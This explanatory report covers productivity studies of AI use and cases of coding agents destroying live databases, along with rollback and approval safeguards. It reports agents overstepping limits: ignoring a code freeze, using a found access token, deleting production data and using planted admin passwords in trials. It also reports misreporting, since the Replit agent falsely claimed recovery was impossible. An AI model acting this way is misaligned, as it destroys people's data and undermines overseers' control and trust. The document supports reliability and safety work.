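From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and students. Typical respondents said that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and that it had made them three times as fast. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the benefit, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as a researcher building an interactive dashboard that the project could have done without.

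Participants said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and some answers exceeded the person's entire pay. The other answers may also be inflated, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how wrong such impressions were in 2025, reported the smallest gains.

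The latest experiment, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This design stops developers from choosing their tasks, and nobody has to work without AI. But its baseline is an older AI, so it does not measure unaided performance. METR has noted that trials may become more expensive as tasks take people longer to do without AI. If researchers respond by only comparing models with each other, they will still learn how fast AI improves, but they will no longer know what people can do without it.

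### Four days without a language model

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of large language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the rest included a junior developer, a DJ and an English teacher. The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure the quality of the participants' work, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

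Work took longer than the participants expected. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and one worked overtime. Others accepted lower-quality work. A graduate student, for example, stopped polishing her English emails to her professor.

Some of the gaps in skill were serious. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" after a long time copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. An undergraduate had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and said she would not have joined the study if she had had one due that week. In that case, a trial that relied on volunteers would have missed her too. Another student saw no reason to learn to code unaided because she was a researcher and never expected to need it.

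Participants had also got out of the habit of asking colleagues for help, and now felt that asking was a burden on others. Part of the old workflow had faded without anyone deciding to remove it, as may have happened in the Kenyan clinics. When the study forced participants to ask people again, two found that human help was sometimes better. Several also understood their work more clearly when they did it alone.

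Oh and colleagues argue that these gaps reflect how people have reorganised their work around AI, rather than a loss of individual skill. For an employer preparing for an outage, this distinction affects the remedy more than the result. Staff who have only changed their habits need time and notice, while those who never learned the skill need training.

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 created a much larger natural experiment. *AI and jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code after losing access, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. Like METR's first trial, the study covers much weaker tools that people had used for only a few months, but it shows that losing AI need not hurt, particularly when the AI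 was giving bad help.

### When an outage costs only time

Suppose a team of programmers completed 12 tasks in a five-day week before it had AI and now completes 20. On a day without AI, it should still complete at least 2.4 tasks, its old daily average. At that rate, it would finish 1.6 fewer tasks than on a normal day with AI, and the outage would only delay work. If the team finishes just one task because nobody understands the code, it has fallen below its unassisted baseline.

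To avoid this, someone on duty has to be able to read the team's code, find bugs in it and release a fix without AI. That person also needs up-to-date documentation, tests that run without the AI, and access to the systems involved. If the only explanation of how a program works is in a chat history on the provider's servers, the team loses it along with the assistant.

A team may also have used AI to build far more software than it could maintain by hand. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding agents increased productivity but made code review a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. People who already struggle to check the code while they have AI will probably find it harder to take over without it.

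A team should also decide in advance which jobs it will postpone during an outage and which it must be able to do by hand. A new feature can usually arrive a day late, but if a hospital's booking system crashes while the assistant is unavailable, every extra hour harms the people who depend on it. The team should leave enough slack in its schedule to absorb the postponed work. If its product relies on the same AI provider, the product needs a fallback too, because customers will lose the service at the same time as the programmers lose their assistant.

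A team can check all this by switching the AI off on an ordinary working day and seeing which tasks get stuck. Software teams have an advantage over most other professions because their code archives and task records often predate their use of AI. They can compare how long similar faults took to fix then and now, although the software may have changed too much for an exact comparison. If people know about the exercise in advance and postpone their hardest work, as METR's developers did, the results will look too good.

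### A second provider as the fallback

One sensible objection to all this practice is that a team can switch to another AI service if one fails, and put the time it would have spent maintaining old skills into useful work. Airliners carry spare flight computers for a similar reason. A second provider brings the arrangement closer to what engineers call fail-operational, because the assistance continues and nobody has to return to the old way of working.

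This can work very well for ordinary outages. Suppose each of two services is down 1% of the time, or 20 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once only 0.01% of the time, or 12 minutes a year, and few teams would think it worth training for that.

The team will be without both services for longer if they share a cause of failure. If just a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a fault that affects both, they will be down at the same time for about two hours a year, roughly ten times as long. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reportedly had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Even if the causes are separate, users who leave a failed service may overload another.

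| Failure | Does a second provider help? |
|---|---|
| One provider's service is down | Yes, if the team has already set up and tested the other |
| A provider closes, raises its prices or suspends the account | Yes |
| Infrastructure that both providers use fails | No |
| The team's own internet connection fails | No, but a model on its own computers could |
| An employer or government bans all such tools | No |
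| The assistant writes faulty code | Sometimes, if the second model does not make the same mistake |
| An agent deletes files or data | No, because the team has to restore them |

Before switching, the team also needs an account with enough capacity, permission to send its code to the second company, and tools that work with both models. Even then, work may be slower with the backup model. In METR's pilot, people helped by the older model took almost twice as long to reach the same result.

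A second provider is least useful when the first assistant gives wrong answers, because people won't switch if they haven't noticed a problem. If they ask both models and get different answers, they still have to work out which is right, and a developer who couldn't catch a bug with one assistant would find that just as hard. The two models can also agree on a wrong answer.

It may therefore be reasonable for programmers to let some old skills lapse. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering a function's exact syntax will matter less as AI tools spread, and a programmer who has forgotten it can look it up or ask another model. Debugging, reading code and understanding how a program is supposed to work are worth maintaining even on a team that has never had an outage, because people also need these skills to check the AI's code when the AI is working normally.

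## Coding agents that delete data

Coding agents are language models that run commands and change files, so they can take wrong actions as well as give wrong help. People need a way to stop or undo those actions, because switching to a second AI provider can't restore a database that an agent has deleted.

Suppose a car rental company wants to remove duplicate customer records from its database. If an assistant only suggests a deletion command, a programmer who distrusts the command can choose not to run it. An agent working on a copy of the database may delete 500 records that aren't duplicates, but the programmer can discard the copy. In both cases, rejecting the AI's output leaves the live database unchanged. If an agent makes the same mistake in the live database, closing the program doesn't restore the records. The company is then worse off than before it used the agent, because its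 staff need those records even when they work without AI.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents with AI agents, 67 of which involved coding agents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. These counts don't give a failure rate, since people also used agents much more in 2026. In 25 incidents the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment or file path.

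### SaaStr and Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform that creates software from users' descriptions. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. He had not realised that the app used a single database for both development and customers, which gave the agent direct access to the live data.

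The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. He announced both the deletion and the recovery on 18 July, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, kept a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days. The deletion was therefore reversible, but the agent's false claim that it wasn't nearly stopped Lemkin from reversing it.

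Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within 72 hours he announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted they could enforce a code freeze.

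### DataTalks.Club

The best-documented case is the deletion of the DataTalks.Club course platform in February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He had let Anthropic's agent Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases to match a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a "state file", and Grigorev had left his on an old computer.

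Without that file, Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file across. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the file and put it into use, which added the live platform to Terraform's list. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. At about 11 pm, the command deleted the servers, the network, the database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automated backups.

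Grigorev couldn't find a usable backup. Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and for trusting backups he had never fully tested. Claude had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, and each night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can be read. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands. It proposes a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself.

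### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.

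One request deleted the live database in nine seconds, along with the backups on the same volume. Nobody could have intervened in that time, so passing the worst-single-action test depended entirely on recovery. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data, but it recovered it within days from its own backups.

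Crane blamed Cursor for safety features that didn't work and Railway for accepting the deletion without confirmation. He also said Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement.

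### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about an interruption at AWS in December 2025. The newspaper reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system used by customers, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Standard, citing the newspaper's report, said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon attributes the event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. It also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

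The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems only after the incident, which The Decoder considers awkward for the company's explanation.

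The two explanations are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. But a comparison with the unassisted baseline also depends on how often engineers did such damage before they had agents, and Amazon's statement doesn't give that frequency.

### Keeping the earlier state

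Version control makes code changes easy to discard, because an agent can work on a separate branch that the team deletes if the work is bad. It doesn't normally store the contents of a database, so teams also need separate test and live databases. The passwords and tokens for each have to be separate too. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but it could access a token that controlled the live one.

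Staged changes let people review what will happen before it takes effect. Railway's dashboard, for example, collects changes to a project and shows the differences, and none takes effect until the user deploys them. Delayed deletion lets people cancel a deletion even after confirming it, as long as somebody notices the mistake in time.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu observe in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. But neither Grigorev nor Crane had arranged that layer, and both depended on copies their providers happened to hold. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

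Other recoveries have been incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that an agent mistook a live database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported the loss of months of work on a television series in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

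### One database change from proposal to rollback

Replit's current process shows how these safeguards work together. Suppose the car rental company asks the agent to rename the "phone" column in its customer table to "mobile".

1. The agent changes the program and the development database. If the result is wrong, the programmer returns both to an earlier checkpoint, and customers notice nothing.
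2. When the programmer publishes the change, Replit flags anything that could remove data. A rename can look like deleting "phone" and creating an empty column called "mobile". The programmer has to confirm that it is a rename, or Replit drops the old data.
3. The programmer opens a preview, which runs the new version on a temporary copy of the live system, and checks that existing customers still have phone numbers.
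4. The programmer approves, and Replit applies the change to the live database.

Suppose the programmer skips the preview, misreads the warning and approves at 10 am. The phone numbers disappear, and somebody notices at 2 pm. Going back to the old code doesn't help, because that code reads a column that no longer exists. Restoring the backup from 2 am brings back the numbers but removes every booking made since then. According to Replit's recovery instructions, the replaced data still exists after a restore, but users need help from support to get it back.

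A better rollback would load the backup into a separate database and copy only the missing phone numbers into the live one. An even safer plan would have been to add "mobile" as a new column, copy the numbers into it and leave "phone" in place for a few weeks. Undoing the change on the first day would then have required little more than going back to the old code.

### Experiments on undo

Kaya and colleagues tested how much damage remains after recovery. They first ran 22 typical mistakes by script, without any AI, on four common databases. With no backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and database permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes, none did. The test conditions favored the backups, because nobody had entered new data between the backup and the mistake. On two of the databases, restoring the data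 did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

The researchers then had small open-weight models carry out tasks such as freeing disk space on nine databases. Agents using the database Cassandra with its default settings destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before a table is emptied or deleted, and a recovery exercise restored everything. On MySQL the loss was permanent in 66 of 432 trials, although the researchers had cleared a change log that might have helped recover the data on a real server. Across the nine databases, more than half of the permanent losses affected only a backup copy stored beside the original. Many of those losses came from a task to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on the list.

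Restricting the agents' permissions gave mixed results. Agents that couldn't delete or empty whole tables could often still delete rows. In the disk-space task, they deleted rows after the database rejected an earlier command in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents used an administrator password that the researchers had planted in a table, similar to how the PocketOS agent used a token it had found. These rates may not apply to commercial agents, because more capable models may behave differently.

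Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes according to what recovery requires:

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a database | The agent may act |
| Restorable | A complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who saw the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | The agent may act, then notify |
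| Compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Creating a table, then deleting it | Ask, or set a budget in advance |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never without a person's approval |

Whether an action can be undone depends on how it is carried out as well as what it does. Until Railway changed its API, customers could undo a volume deletion made from the dashboard but, as far as they knew, not one made by a direct API request.

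Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent edits it. Restoring a snapshot of the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. In another test, a standard command meant to undo the agent's latest saved version of a program instead removed a colleague's newer version from the branch and left the agent's in place.

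Other researchers try to undo whole sequences of actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse. *Planarian* (2026) combines snapshots of the agent's own computer with compensating actions for outside services. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this works only if those compensating actions exist and succeed. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory.

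Trying to recover lost data can cause more damage. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, some agents deleted live copies of data to force a repair. Opening a damaged database before saving the evidence could also destroy the pages needed to restore it. A team that has just lost data should therefore be careful about letting the same agent try to recover it.

### What rollback can't reach

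Restoring a database doesn't reverse effects outside it, such as a sent email or a leaked file. A company can refund a payment, but the customer may already have missed the rent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites several 2026 works showing that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may also repeat an outside action unless the system has recorded that it already happened. For example, an agent that sends an invoice, crashes and resumes from a checkpoint saved before it sent the invoice could send it twice.

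Some recoveries are also possible only for a limited time. ClickHouse, one of the databases in Kaya and colleagues' study, lets users restore a deleted table for eight minutes by default. Railway's delay is 48 hours, and the history used to recover SaaStr's data typically went back no more than a week. These limits suit a deletion that is noticed quickly, such as one that takes a website offline, but not an error that looks normal.

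Suppose an agent changes how a program rounds prices, and an accountant notices three weeks later. By then the company has sent 4,000 wrong invoices, customers have paid them, and staff have prepared a tax return from the totals. Restoring the old database would delete three weeks of real sales and leave the sent invoices unchanged. The company has to correct the records one by one, so it needs a log of which ones the change affected. Before such a change, a team should ask how it would find and correct the results a month later, when a backup will no longer be enough.

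### Approval and code review

Requiring approval before irreversible steps can produce many requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which no attack took place and found that their gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without one. A person who supervises 40 such runs a day would get about 63 requests, nearly all for legitimate work, and might soon approve them without reading. The replay didn't involve real supervisors, so it didn't measure how many harmful requests they would catch.

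Reading a command carefully isn't always enough either. Grigorev told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, and he saw the agent announce the command that deleted his data. He could tell from its name that it would delete everything on the list, but not that the list had changed. A useful approval request would have displayed "delete the live database and 2.5 years of student work". In the interview, Grigorev argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

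A description of the effects helps only if the reviewer reads and understands it. Talk Python recounts a second-hand case in which an AI slightly renamed a database. Terraform treated the change as an instruction to delete the live database and create a new one, and nobody checked the list of differences. A programmer who has lost the habit of reading code is more likely to miss a deletion in such a list. Coding agents have also made review a bottleneck at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, which puts reviewers under pressure.

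Waghmare and Sufi's study contains an example of review by approval. Sufi checked the classes of 148 tools, but checked 139 of them by approving an AI's proposed ratings in batches. At least one of the AI's proposed ratings was wrong. It classed a browser tool as having no effect, although the tool could write to a file. The paper reports this and doesn't treat the ratings as an independent check.

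*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a software project at Vercel in which agents write 25% to 35% of the accepted changes and a person approves every one. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844 in four weeks. These figures come from the team itself and don't include how many faulty changes the reviewers stopped. A team could test its reviewers by adding a few known faults, including a rename that drops data, to the changes awaiting review in a test project and counting how many they approve.
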